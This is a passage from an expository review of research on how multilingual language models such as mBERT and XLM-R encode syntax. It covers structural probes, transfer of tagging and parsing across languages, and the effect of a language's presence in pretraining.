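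A program builds a minimum spanning tree for a new sentence by joining the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on. It skips any pair that would close a loop and stops when every word is connected. Suppose a probe puts "chased" and "a" 0.8 apart instead of 2, and "chased" and "cat" 1.3 apart instead of 1, but gets all the other distances right. The program joins "chased" to "a" first and later "a" to "cat". It then skips the correct link from "chased" to "cat", so three of the four links are right and the UUAS is 75%.

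UUAS depends mostly on short distances, since a probe could get a perfect score while misjudging the distance between every pair of words that are far apart in the tree. Chi and colleagues therefore also report a rank correlation between the predicted and true distances for all pairs, and it led to the same conclusions.

### Eleven languages with and without their own trees

mBERT's seventh and eighth layers, out of 12, gave the best trees. Matrices with more than about 64 to 128 rows brought no further gain, so the syntax that this probe can find occupies a small part of the 768-dimensional space.

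For each test language, the researchers trained probes on its own treebank, on each of the other ten separately, on those ten combined, and on all eleven. Their two baselines were the rule that joins neighbouring words and the version of mBERT with randomised attention layers, and they compared the probes' UUAS with the better of the two.

| Test language | Better baseline | Best single other language | Ten others | All eleven | Own trees only | Share of gain from ten others |
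|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 53.0 | 73.2 (Czech) | 73.7 | 75.1 | 77.1 | 86% |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 68.6 (Czech) | 70.4 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 85% |
| Spanish | 55.3 | 75.8 (French) | 75.5 | 77.6 | 79.4 | 84% |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 69.0 (French) | 70.8 | 73.1 | 74.4 | 81% |
| Czech | 57.3 | 74.7 (German) | 77.8 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 78% |
| French | 61.2 | 74.3 (Spanish) | 76.4 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 76% |
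| Finnish | 54.9 | 69.8 (Czech) | 70.7 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 74% |
| German | 55.2 | 70.8 (English) | 75.1 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 71% |
| Persian | 52.6 | 61.3 (Czech) | 63.3 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 59% |
| English | 57.4 | 65.4 (French) | 68.9 | 75.9 | 80.1 | 51% |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 51.1 (English) | 51.3 | 57.8 | 66.3 | 32% |
| Average | 54.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 70.5% |

(The French score with its own trees is 81.3 in the study's main results but 84.0 in an appendix. With the higher score, the share for French would be 67%.)

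The last column uses a scale from Chi's *finding crosslingual syntax*, a plain-language account of the study. The baseline is 0% and a probe trained on the test language is 100%. On average, that probe gains 22.0 points over the baseline. A probe trained on the best single other language gains 13.7 points, or 62.3% of the possible improvement, and one trained on all ten others gains 15.5, or 70.5%. Training on trees in the test language therefore gains only about 6.4 points more than training on trees in the ten others.

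The 62.3% overestimates what one other language can offer, because the researchers picked the best of ten languages after seeing the scores. The average UUAS over all 110 pairs of different languages in the appendix is 60.7, a score that achieves about 27% of the possible gain. In 22 of the pairs, the probe did worse than the better baseline, and 16 of those probes were trained on Chinese, Arabic or Persian.

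The probe trained on all eleven languages recovers 88% of the possible gain, but its training data included trees from the test language, so this figure doesn't measure how much trees from other languages help. In every language, it did worse than a probe trained only on that language's trees. The missing 12% is lost because a single matrix had to fit all eleven languages.

When a probe isn't trained on a language's own trees, its score falls by 15.0 points in Chinese and by 5.9 in Czech. A lack of training data in other languages can't explain the poor Chinese result. *Is German secretly a Slavic language?* (Mysiak and Cyranka, 2023) reports 3,996 training sentences for the Chinese treebank and more than 150,000 in total for eight of the ten others. The amount of pretraining text doesn't explain the pattern well either. English has by far the largest Wikipedia, yet it loses more than any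 language except Chinese.

### How many trees the borrowed labels replace

The 6.4-point advantage comes from treebanks with thousands of sentences. Mysiak and Cyranka measured how it changes with fewer sentences. They trained structural probes on mBERT with 100 to 10,000 sentences from each of up to 17 languages and tested them on eight Slavic ones. Five of the eight (Slovene, Russian, Polish, Czech and Belarusian) had 10,000 sentences of their own. The table averages the published scores for those five and compares probes trained on the language's own trees with probes trained on the same number of German trees.

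| Training sentences | UUAS with own trees | UUAS with German trees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 62.8 | 58.8 | 4.0 |
| 2,500 | 74.1 | 68.6 | 5.4 |
| 5,000 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 5.8 |
| 7,500 | 80.1 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 81.0 | 74.2 | 6.8 |

When probes were trained on 100 sentences, the language of those sentences made almost no difference. With more sentences, training on the test language's own trees gave higher scores, but 10,000 German trees still matched about 2,500 trees in the test language. These scores also fill the gap in the learning curve between 1,000 and 3,664 sentences. The score is still rising steeply at 1,000 sentences and levels off after about 5,000.

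Small samples can be misleading. With 1,000 sentences each, probes trained on 12 other languages beat the Polish probe on Polish. The Polish probe also did badly on every other test language, so its random sample of sentences may have been poor. Mysiak and Cyranka conclude that such comparisons need at least 5,000 sentences per language. With 10,000, the probes trained on Slavic languages did best on average across the eight test languages, the German probe came next and the Finnish probe came last. A randomised mBERT did not produce this order on Polish, the only language they tested it on.

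The same experiment compares the effects of pretraining and labelled trees. A probe on the randomised mBERT scored 53.9 on Polish after training on 10,000 Polish trees. A probe on the pretrained mBERT scored 69.2 on Polish after training on 10,000 Finnish trees, even though Finnish was the least helpful of the training languages with that many trees. For Polish, then, pretraining mattered much more than having labelled trees in the language itself.

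The probe that Limisiewicz and Mareček shared across languages also did well without labels in the test language. After training on 4,000 sentences from each of eight other languages, it found the right head for 61.8% of words on average in Chinese, Basque, Slovene and Finnish. By interpolation, their probe with a separate rotation for each language would need about 400 labelled sentences in the test language to match that.

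### Shared syntactic subspaces

The rows of B span the part of mBERT's vector space that carries information about tree distance. Chi and colleagues call this a syntactic subspace. Each language's probe has its own subspace, and if mBERT represents syntax similarly in two languages, their subspaces should be close together.

The researchers measured closeness as the average angle between two languages' subspaces, which is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones. French and Spanish are the closest pair, at 54°, and Czech and Chinese are the furthest apart, at 62°. If the subspaces had 128 dimensions, as in some of the study's experiments, two unrelated ones would be about 69° apart. The languages' subspaces therefore overlap more than they would by chance, but they are far from identical.

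For each test language, Chi and colleagues then ranked the training languages by angle and by how well their probes transferred to it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78 on average. The appendix suggests that this average includes each language's comparison with itself, which has an angle of zero and nearly always the best score. Without those comparisons, the published tables give about 0.72. The correlation is only about 0.4 for Persian and 0.2 for Chinese, so the angle is least informative for two of the languages where transfer works worst.

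Limisiewicz and Mareček found that an mBERT probe shared by nine languages predicted tree distances less well in Chinese, Basque and Arabic than separate probes did. When they first applied a separate rotation to each language's vectors, the loss disappeared. This suggests that mBERT encodes trees in much the same form in these languages but in differently oriented subspaces. The loss from sharing correlated more strongly with a language's grammatical similarity to English than with the size of its Wikipedia.

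Chi and colleagues also tested whether a probe can recover a word order that is rare or absent in its training language. In German and English, adjectives come before the noun, while in Arabic and Indonesian they nearly always follow it. French has both orders. The researchers tested probes from nine languages on French adjectives and recorded how often they linked each one to its noun:

| Usual order in the training languages | French adjectives before the noun | French adjectives after the noun |
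|---|---|---|
| Adjective first (six languages) | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Noun first (three languages) | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Both groups did about two points better on adjectives after the noun, so neither had a clear advantage on its familiar order. This fits a shared subspace, but the test is easy because French adjectives usually stand right beside their nouns. A probe that just linked neighbouring words would get most of them right, and the study gives no baseline for comparison.

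The vectors do retain some information about word order. For each link, the researchers subtracted the dependent's point from the head's and plotted the differences in two dimensions. Subjects, objects and other relations formed separate clusters, and English and French examples of a relation fell into the same cluster, although the probe was never given the relations' names. But adjectives before and after the noun formed two clusters, even though Universal Dependencies gives them the same label.

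These clusters are only a visual impression. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) calculated how far apart pairs of languages' relations lie in mBERT, using 24 languages, and compared these distances with a linguistic measure of how much the languages' grammars differ. The correlation was 0.80, but it was 0.72 for mBERT's word vectors before any context is added and 0.68 with randomised layers. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on mBERT's trained layers.

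### Languages absent from pretraining

Chi and colleagues chose their 11 languages because each had a large treebank and was in mBERT's pretraining data. Their study shows that a probe trained on other languages' treebanks can recover syntax in a language that mBERT was pretrained on, but it provides no evidence about languages missing from the pretraining data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?*, offer some evidence on absent languages, though for parts of speech instead of trees. They trained a two-layer network on mBERT's vectors with labelled data from 28 languages and tested it on others. These are its accuracies for five languages absent from pretraining:

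| Language | No labelled sentences | 50 labelled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Faroese | 84.6% | 86.3% |
| Swiss German | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Warlpiri (Australia) | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| Sanskrit | 45.2% | 52.0% |
| Naija (Nigerian Pidgin) | 37.7% | 64.3% |
| Average | 56.8% | 66.4% |

(The study also marks Breton as absent, but Breton is on mBERT's list of pretraining languages.)

The same results include ten languages that were in pretraining but not among the 28. They average 76.6% without labelled sentences and 80.8% with 50. Languages absent from pretraining average about 20 points lower without labelled sentences and about 14 points lower with 50. Most of that reduction in the gap comes from Naija, whose vocabulary is largely English. mBERT's vectors evidently contained useful information about Naija that the network could not use until it had a few examples.

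A language need not be in the pretraining data to benefit from other languages' labels. Probes did better on Faroese, which was absent from pretraining but is closely related to Icelandic and the Scandinavian languages, than on eight of the ten languages that were present. They did worse on Warlpiri and Sanskrit than on all ten, although Sanskrit has several relatives in the pretraining data and Warlpiri has none. Only five of the languages tested were absent from pretraining, which is too few to separate the effect of presence from the effects of relatedness, script and genre.

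### How far to trust the structural probe

Researchers have since tested the structural probe on newer and larger models. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, applied it to two left-to-right models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and to BERT-large, an English encoder from 2018. They trained the probes on English web text and then tested them on both ordinary sentences and 80,000 artificial ones, each built to vary one feature at a time. They found several features that mislead the probe:

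- **Distance in the sentence.** The further apart two linked words are, the less often the probe connects them. When the researchers put adverbs between a subject and its verb, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 40 percentage points.
- **Depth in the tree.** Accuracy falls for links inside nested clauses. At a depth of ten, the probe did no better than the model's raw vectors without any trained matrix.
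- **Nouns in between.** In a sentence like "The dog near the cat barks", the probe tends to link the verb to "cat" as well as to "dog". It makes fewer such mistakes with "cats", which doesn't match the singular verb.
- **Ungrammatical verbs.** Errors become more common when the verb has the wrong form, as in "The dog near the cat bark".

A word's predictability from its context made little difference. Overall, the probe still recovered far more links than the raw vectors or a rule based on distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which may have biased the probe towards such links. They also note that the models themselves may not represent every sentence correctly.

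A probe's preference for linking nearby words would carry over to any language, and it would help most where linked words usually stand together. Chi and colleagues' results fit this. The rule that joins neighbouring words scores highest in Arabic, where a probe trained without Arabic trees loses only 2.4 points, and lowest in English, where a probe trained without English trees loses 11.2. Across all 11 languages, the rank correlation between the rule's score and the size of the loss is about −0.7. Some of the apparent transfer of syntax may therefore come from this preference. The preference can't explain all of it, since the probes trained on ten other languages beat the rule by an average of 22.5 points.

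UUAS is also a poor predictor of how well a model handles grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave the correct sentence of an English minimal pair the higher probability. Across the models, UUAS explained only about 5% of the variation in these scores, and the relation was not statistically significant. The researchers also compared whether the probe found the crucial link with whether the model chose the correct sentence. For most models, the two results agreed only 40% to 60% of the time on three of the four hardest sets of sentences about agreement and related constructions.

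Agarwal and colleagues expect the same result in other languages but tested only English. Their finding is consistent with *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles. Of the 147 reviewed studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntax, with little difference between kinds of grammatical structure. When researchers instead tested models' choices between sentences, some structures were much harder than others. Graichen and colleagues conclude that success with a probe does not reliably measure how well a model represents syntax or whether the model uses it.

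The 70.5% is therefore a share of the syntax that one matrix can extract, which may differ from the syntax mBERT uses to predict words. To find out whether languages share the structure a model uses, researchers have to alter the model's internal vectors and see how its predictions change, as in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

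## Which languages transfer to which: tagging and parsing across many language pairs

Chi and colleagues tested transfer between only eleven languages, all in mBERT's pretraining data. Larger studies train a tagger or parser on one source language and test it on many target languages, some of which are absent from the pretraining data. With thousands of source-target pairs, researchers can estimate how much presence in pretraining matters compared with a shared family, script or word order.

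### Tagging from 65 languages to 105

In *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022) fine-tuned the base version of XLM-R for part-of-speech tagging, separately on each of 65 source languages. They tested each tagger on 105 target languages, which gives 6,825 combinations. XLM-R's pretraining data include 53 of the sources and 58 of the targets.

The researchers trained every tagger on 1,000 batches of ten sentences, but the number of different sentences varied because the source treebanks ranged from 127 sentences to 163,106. They took a random sample for the 25 languages with more than 10,000 sentences and repeated sentences for the other 40. Each sentence in a treebank of 127 would have been used about 79 times.

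More labels in the source language soon stopped improving transfer. In trial runs with the four largest treebanks, the German and Russian taggers did best on other languages after only 1,250 sentences, while accuracy on the source language itself kept rising with longer training. De Vries and colleagues suggest that very small treebanks may explain why Marathi, Tamil and Hebrew were poor sources, since each had fewer than 200 training sentences. The Hebrew figure looks wrong, because Martínez-García, Badia and Barnes (2021), in *Evaluating morphological typology in zero-shot cross-lingual transfer*, used 5,241 Hebrew training sentences from Universal Dependencies.

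On average, a tagger labelled 94.1% of words correctly in the language it was trained on and 57.4% in others. The study shows the accuracy of individual pairs only as colours in a chart, but it identifies English and Swedish as each other's best source. *From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) used the same version of XLM-R but kept it frozen. Its tagger, trained on English, reached 85.5% accuracy on Swedish but only 19.3% on Japanese, though both languages are in XLM-R's pretraining data.

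### Presence compared with family, script and word order

De Vries and colleagues analysed the whole grid with a mixed-effects regression. This is an ordinary regression that also gives each source, each target and each target family its own adjustment. Without the adjustments, one unusually easy test set would count as 65 separate pieces of evidence. The baseline accuracy is 42.2%, and these are the effects:

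| Predictor | Effect in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Target in pretraining | +19.2 | 2.5 |
| Vocabulary distance, from smallest to largest | −12.7 | 1.0 |
| Both languages in pretraining (extra) | +7.4 | misprinted |
| Same family | +6.8 | misprinted |
| Source in pretraining | +5.6 | 2.0 |
| Same type of script, such as alphabetic | +3.6 | 0.4 |
| Same script | +1.4 | 0.3 |
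| Same order of subject, object and verb | +1.3 | 0.2 |

The study reports every predictor as significant at the 1% level, but it prints two standard errors that equal their effects, which would make those two effects insignificant. Vocabulary distance is based on a comparison of the pronunciation of 40 basic words. The researchers also considered the size of the source treebank, but it is not in the final model, which kept only predictors that improved the fit.

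The target language's presence in pretraining adds 19.2 points if the source is absent from pretraining and 26.6 if the source is present. Sharing a family, a script and a word order together adds 13.1 points, and going from the largest vocabulary distance to the smallest adds another 12.7. So when the source is in pretraining, the target's presence adds about as many points as going from the least similar pair of languages to the most similar.

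For English and Swedish, which share every feature in the table, the formula predicts about 81% if their vocabulary distance is halfway along the scale. If XLM-R's pretraining data had contained no Swedish, the formula would predict about 55%.

A close relative in pretraining can partly make up for a language's absence. Of the 12 source languages absent from XLM-R's pretraining data, nine were among the worst quarter of sources. The other three, Faroese, Old East Slavic and Western Armenian, are each mutually intelligible in writing with a language in that data. Counting those three as present raises the share of variation that the predictors explain from 47.1% to 54.6%.

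Labelled data in a language also makes up for much of the effect of its absence from pretraining. The tagger scored at least 84.2% on each of the 12 source languages absent from pretraining, including Gothic, Wolof and Maltese, when it was trained on labelled sentences in that language. Without such labels, Romanian, the best source for absent languages, averaged 49.8% on them, compared with 81.5% on languages in pretraining. The 12 are only some of the absent target languages, so this is not a matched comparison, but it suggests that absence from pretraining lowers a tagger's accuracy much less once it has labelled sentences in the language. These scores were measured after fine-tuning, so they don't show that XLM-R already represented the grammar of Gothic.

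### Why tagging is easier than recovering trees

A tagger can do well using little information about sentence structure. In "The dog chased a cat", it only has to label "cat" as a noun. Most words have the same part of speech in nearly every sentence where they appear, so recognising the word is usually enough. A parser has to attach "cat" to "chased" rather than "dog", and for labelled attachment score (LAS) it must also identify "cat" as the object.

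Differences in word order also harm parsing more than tagging. A parser trained on English learns to search for objects after the verb, which is the wrong side in Turkish or Japanese, where the verb normally comes last. The object is still a noun in either position, so its tag doesn't change. In Lauscher and colleagues' experiments, mBERT-based models trained only on English tagged 64.8% of words correctly on average in 12 other languages, but found the right head for only 49.8%.

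Vocabulary may therefore partly explain why a language's presence in the pretraining data had a large effect in the tagging study. Pretraining on a language exposes the model to that language's common words in many contexts, and this could be enough to tag them without representing the syntax tree.

### Parsing from English

Lauscher and colleagues used English as the only source and kept mBERT and XLM-R frozen for tagging and parsing. Their parser scores every pair of words as a possible link, so it is much more powerful than a linear probe. All 12 targets were in both models' pretraining data, so the study tests the amount of pretraining text but not presence. It compared the scores with the amount of text and with several measures of similarity to English:

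| Task and model | Correlation with syntactic similarity | Correlation with amount of text |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing, mBERT | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Parsing, XLM-R | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Tagging, mBERT | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Tagging, XLM-R | 0.68 | 0.54 |

With 12 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Parsing scores therefore correlate significantly with both similarity and the amount of pretraining text, while tagging scores correlate significantly only with similarity. When Lauscher and colleagues chose the combination of measures that best predicted mBERT's scores on new languages, syntactic similarity received almost all the weight for both tasks, but the amount of pretraining text did for answering questions about a text. They suggest that a model needs more text to learn meaning than structure.

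XLM-R's parsing scores correlated more strongly with similarity to English in sound systems (0.83) and with geographical closeness to English (0.80) than with syntactic similarity. XLM-R processes text, so a language's sounds and location don't directly affect how well it parses the language. The measures probably all separate European languages from the rest, and they overlap too much for a sample of 12 languages to show which one matters.

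The summary of results also mistakenly gives Hindi the same losses as Hebrew on every tagging and parsing test. The detailed results put mBERT's parsing score at 33.6 for Hindi and 55.1 for Hebrew. If the correlations used the wrong Hindi figures, they would be slightly off.

### What a few labelled sentences add

Lauscher and colleagues then continued training on a small number of sentences in the target language. The table gives mBERT's results, with accuracy for tagging and UAS for parsing. The table's averages are calculated from the study's detailed results for the 12 target languages. The study's own averages appear to include English, which understates the gains.

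| Labelled target sentences | Tagging, average | Parsing, average | Parsing, Swedish | Parsing, Turkish | Parsing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 76.9 | 45.2 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 78.9 | 64.7 | 76.9 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| 100 | 86.4 | 73.4 | 80.1 | 57.7 | 85.8 |
| 1,000 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 68.3 | 92.2 |

Ten sentences raised the average parsing score by 15 points and the Japanese score by 40. Annotating them would cost about three dollars at the crowdsourcing price the researchers cite, 28 cents per sentence. In Limisiewicz and Mareček's experiment, ten sentences added almost nothing when a probe had to learn a new rotation for the language. The parser here had already learned from thousands of English trees, so it may have needed the ten sentences mainly to adjust to a different word order.

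Japanese had the lowest parsing score of the 12 languages with no labelled target sentences and the highest with 1,000. Across all 12, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.08, so the first is practically useless for predicting the second. Because mBERT stayed frozen, the information the parser used for Japanese was already in mBERT's vectors. A low zero-shot score may therefore mean that the target language differs from the source, rather than that the model has learned little of the target's syntax.

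With only 100 target-language sentences, English labels no longer helped the tagger, which scored 87.1% with or without them. The researchers report the same pattern for parsing but give no figures.

A thousand labelled sentences added 27.6 points to tagging accuracy, about the same as the 26.6 points that the target language's presence in pretraining added in the tagging study. The two figures come from different models and languages, so the comparison is rough. Both gains are measured from zero labelled target sentences, where there is most room to improve.

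### Parsing from 70 languages to 153

The results from English do not show whether transfer from other languages follows the same pattern. Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, covered 263 languages across three tasks. For tagging and parsing, they tested existing UDPipe 2 models for 70 source languages on 153 target languages. These models combine mBERT vectors with their own word and character vectors. The parsers' average labelled attachment score (LAS) was 78.4 on the source language and 20.6 on other languages.

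Blaschke and colleagues compared how different parsers did on the same target, to avoid comparing easy test sets with hard ones. Parsers did better when their source was syntactically similar to the target, with an average correlation of 0.57, or 0.69 for targets in mBERT's pretraining data. For tagging, the correlation was only 0.37 overall, which fits the idea that a tagger depends less on sentence structure.

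The size of the source treebank hardly mattered. Its average correlation with the scores was close to zero, though the researchers counted every non-significant correlation as zero, which makes weak relations look weaker. Choosing the source language with the most labelled data gave a parser 21 LAS points worse than the best available one, compared with 7 points worse for the syntactically most similar source. These results are about labels in the source language, so they don't conflict with the large gains from labels in the target language.

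Blaschke and colleagues estimated the effect of a target language's presence in pretraining by fitting a regression to the 19 sources and 31 targets with complete linguistic data. A comparison within one target cannot measure this effect, because presence is the same for every parser tested on that target. In the regression, a target's presence in mBERT's pretraining data added 22 points to tagging accuracy and 12 points to LAS. The tagging estimate is close to that of de Vries and colleagues, although the two studies used different models.

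For tagging, presence had about as large an effect as going from no syntactic similarity to complete similarity (21 points). For parsing, going from none to complete added 53 points, and presence had the same effect as a rise of about 0.23 on the similarity scale, which runs from 0 to 1. By these estimates, choosing a suitable source language can matter more than presence for parsing.

Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*, controlled the labelled data more strictly by capping every source at 2,000 sentences. They trained a program to predict which of 18 sources would make the best tagger for each of 21 targets. A score of 1 would mean its top five matched the true top five exactly. With XLM-R, the program scored 0.83 when it had detailed grammatical features and measures of the treebanks' contents, and 0.71 without the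 treebank measures. With mBERT, leaving out the treebank measures made its predictions slightly better.

For both models, the most useful single feature was how closely the languages are related. The next two were the share of words the treebanks have in common and the variety of the source treebank's vocabulary. A treebank's contents can therefore affect transfer even when its size is fixed. Rice and colleagues can't compare this effect with that of a language's presence in pretraining, because XLM-R's pretraining data include all 21 languages.

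### Absent languages in a 2026 parsing study

Lowphansirikul, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping*, report parsing scores by both presence and amount of pretraining text. Their parser adds small trainable modules to a frozen encoder. It learned from 13 large treebanks, and the researchers tested it on 28 languages for which it had no labelled trees. These are its average LAS scores before they applied their own method:

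| Encoder | Absent | Least text | Middle group | Most text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 27.5 | 51.1 (up to 50 MB) | 49.8 (50 to 100 MB) | 62.6 (over 200 MB) |
| XLM-R | 27.8 | 47.1 (up to 4 GB) | 64.0 (4 to 10 GB) | 73.8 (over 10 GB) |

In both encoders, the languages with the least pretraining text scored about 20 points or more above those with none. Languages with more text scored a further 12 points higher in mBERT and 27 in XLM-R. This is better evidence that the amount of text matters than the thirteen-treebank study provides, but the groups are small. Only nine of the 28 languages were in mBERT's pretraining data, and the "least text" group consists of Breton, Tagalog and Yoruba. The gap for absent languages would probably be wider if the researchers had included Amharic and Assyrian, because mBERT's vocabulary cannot represent most of their words.

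Their method trains the encoder further on English sentences, without labels in any target language. To help the encoder cope with unfamiliar word orders, it reorders a sentence such as "The cat is scratching a fluffy mat" into "The cat a fluffy mat is scratching" and trains the encoder to represent both versions alike.

With mBERT, parsing improved mainly for languages in pretraining. The best of 16 versions raised their LAS by 1.3 points on average, and by 3.6 for the three with the least pretraining text, but lowered the absent languages' LAS by 0.4. No version raised the absent languages' average by more than 0.23. One explanation is that the encoder must already have learned something about a language before this training can make it easier to parse. But a smaller version of mBERT improved only on absent languages, and XLM-R did not improve. The gains are also much smaller than the 28-point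 gap between present and absent languages in mBERT.

Lowphansirikul and colleagues also tried to read trees from mBERT's representations without training a probe. UUAS was 59.6 for languages in pretraining and 55.8 for absent ones. The gap seems more likely to be small because the method mostly links neighbouring words, which works in any language, than because mBERT represents absent languages almost as well. The study has no baseline to test this. Warlpiri, which is absent from pretraining, had the highest score of the 28 languages, 90.5, probably because its test sentences are very short.

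### Why regression struggles to separate the causes

De Vries and colleagues tested 6,825 language pairs, but the target's presence in pretraining varies only across the 105 target languages. Its effect therefore has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 0.2 for word order, which varies from pair to pair. The 95% interval for the effect of presence runs from about 14 to 24 points, so the effect is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

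The larger difficulty is that languages in pretraining also differ from absent ones in other ways. They tend to have more speakers, more text online, larger treebanks and more relatives among the sources, 45 of which are Indo-European. The regression doesn't control for the amount of pretraining text, so its estimate of the effect of presence includes the effect of amount. The estimate may also include the effect of harder test sets, if treebanks for absent languages contain more unusual kinds of text.

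Martínez-García and colleagues found that XLM-R taggers trained on languages like German and Spanish averaged 82.3% on other languages of that type. They averaged only 43.5% on Arabic, Hebrew, Algerian and Maltese, which build words by changing the vowels around a root of consonants. Word structure may explain part of the gap, but Maltese is also absent from XLM-R's pretraining data.

When two predictors are strongly correlated, a regression can even reverse the sign of one's effect. In Blaschke and colleagues' data, family relatedness and vocabulary similarity correlate at 0.87. With both in the regression, relatedness appears to raise LAS by up to 36 points and similar vocabulary appears to lower it by up to 13. Similar vocabulary almost certainly doesn't make parsing harder. The regression overestimates the effect of relatedness, and the negative coefficient for vocabulary offsets the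 excess.

Wu and Dredze ran into the same problem with pretraining text itself, where the sign changed for Wikipedia size. Their regression therefore can't show what would happen if mBERT had more text in a language and the same labels.

The effect of script is also hard to isolate, because related languages often share one. Blaschke and colleagues converted all their topic-classification texts into Latin letters, but transfer results still differed between pairs that had originally shared a script and pairs that had not. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) reports that pairs with a common script transfer better on average. Yet a model using only script predicted the scores of individual pairs barely better than chance.

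The topic experiment comes closest to equal conditions because every language had translations of the same 701 training sentences. A small classifier on frozen mBERT vectors averaged 68.3% when both the source and target languages were in pretraining, 46.5% when only the target was, 36.1% when only the source was and 33.2% when neither was. As in the tagging study, the target's presence mattered more than the source's, and having both brought an extra gain. Differences in treebank size and genre can't explain this result. But recognising a topic requires little syntax, and the languages still differ in family, script and amount of text. Only pretraining the same model with and without a language can hold those factors fixed.

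## Adding a language's text to pretraining

Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Kann (2022), in *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They pretrained ten models from scratch, starting with English alone and adding Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Spanish, Greek, Finnish, Indonesian and Turkish one at a time. In a second series, they started with English and added German, Swedish, Dutch and Danish.

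Every model used the architecture and vocabulary of the base version of XLM-R. The training data included about 200 MB of Wikipedia text per language, which was all that was available for Hindi. Because the vocabulary stayed the same, adding a language's text did not change how the model split that language's words. Each model trained on roughly 150 million tokens, which took about four days on one consumer graphics card.

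The researchers then fine-tuned each model as a part-of-speech tagger on English sentences and tested it on 29 languages. Twelve of these were in at least one model's pretraining text, and the other 17 were in none. The labelled data was the same for every model, so a difference between two models on the same language must come from the pretraining text or from chance.

### Before and after a language joins

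Tagging accuracy rose sharply when a language was added to the pretraining text. Fujinuma and colleagues show these increases only in a chart, but they give figures for a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. As with tagging, all the labelled data was in English.

| Language added | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
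|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.3% | 45.7% | 11.4 |
| Chinese | 33.6% | 48.5% | 14.9 |
| Arabic | 33.6% | 46.0% | 12.4 |
| Hindi | 35.0% | 46.2% | 11.2 |
| German | 37.5% | 53.6% | 16.1 |

Before the researchers added a language's text to pretraining, the models scored close to chance in that language, and text in unrelated languages hardly helped. Hindi scores stayed between 34% and 35% as Russian, Chinese and Arabic were added. The task depends more on meaning than on syntax, so the size of these gains does not carry over to parsing. But the gains directly measure the effect of a language's presence in pretraining when nothing else about the language changes.

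Adding text in a related language can greatly improve tagging accuracy. Adding Russian raised accuracy on Bulgarian by 31.2 points, and adding Hindi raised accuracy on Marathi by 9.3 points. In the thirteen-treebank study, pretraining added 42.6 points to mBERT's Bulgarian score, but it was unclear how much of that gain came from other Slavic languages. A good part of it likely did, given the tagging result for Bulgarian, although the two scores measure different things.

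Some of Bulgarian's gain must come from sharing an alphabet with Russian. The English-only model had seen almost no Cyrillic, so its vectors for Bulgarian word pieces were close to their random starting values. Adding Russian text trained many of those vectors. In Fujinuma and colleagues' regression on all the tagging results, accuracy was 6.1 points higher for languages that shared a script with at least one pretraining language, and 2.2 points higher for those that shared a family. Similarity in grammar had no measurable effect (0.1 points).

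De Vries and colleagues found a much smaller effect of script, 1.4 points. Their tagger used XLM-R, whose pretraining text covers all the major scripts, and they compared the script of the test language with that of the labelled data. In the smaller models, a script could be missing from pretraining. A shared script probably matters a great deal when the script would otherwise be missing, and little when it would be there anyway. Fujinuma and colleagues also don't specify whether their regression left out languages that were in pretraining. If it included them, each would count as sharing a script with itself, and the estimated effect of script would include part of the effect of the language's presence in pretraining.

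For the 17 languages absent from the pretraining text, average accuracy rose until the text included six languages and then levelled off. The Germanic series helped less, and it changed accuracy by less than 10 points in languages outside the Germanic, Romance and Uralic families.

For six of the absent languages, the researchers continued pretraining on a small amount of text in the language, making 40 passes over a translation of the Bible. Accuracy rose overall, and some unrelated languages became useful. With the Bible text, adding Turkish to the original pretraining text raised accuracy on Farsi by 9.8 points and adding Greek raised accuracy on Hebrew by 7.7 points, but neither gain appeared without it.

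They found the same pattern in two larger public models, pretrained on 17 and 100 languages, which they tested on Maltese, Wolof, Yoruba, Erzya and Northern Sami. Without text in the test language, the two models did about equally well, except on Northern Sami, which has relatives only among the 100 languages. The 100-language model was clearly better when text in the test language was added. Pretraining on many other languages seems to prepare a model to learn a new one quickly, but the model still needs some text in the new language to benefit.

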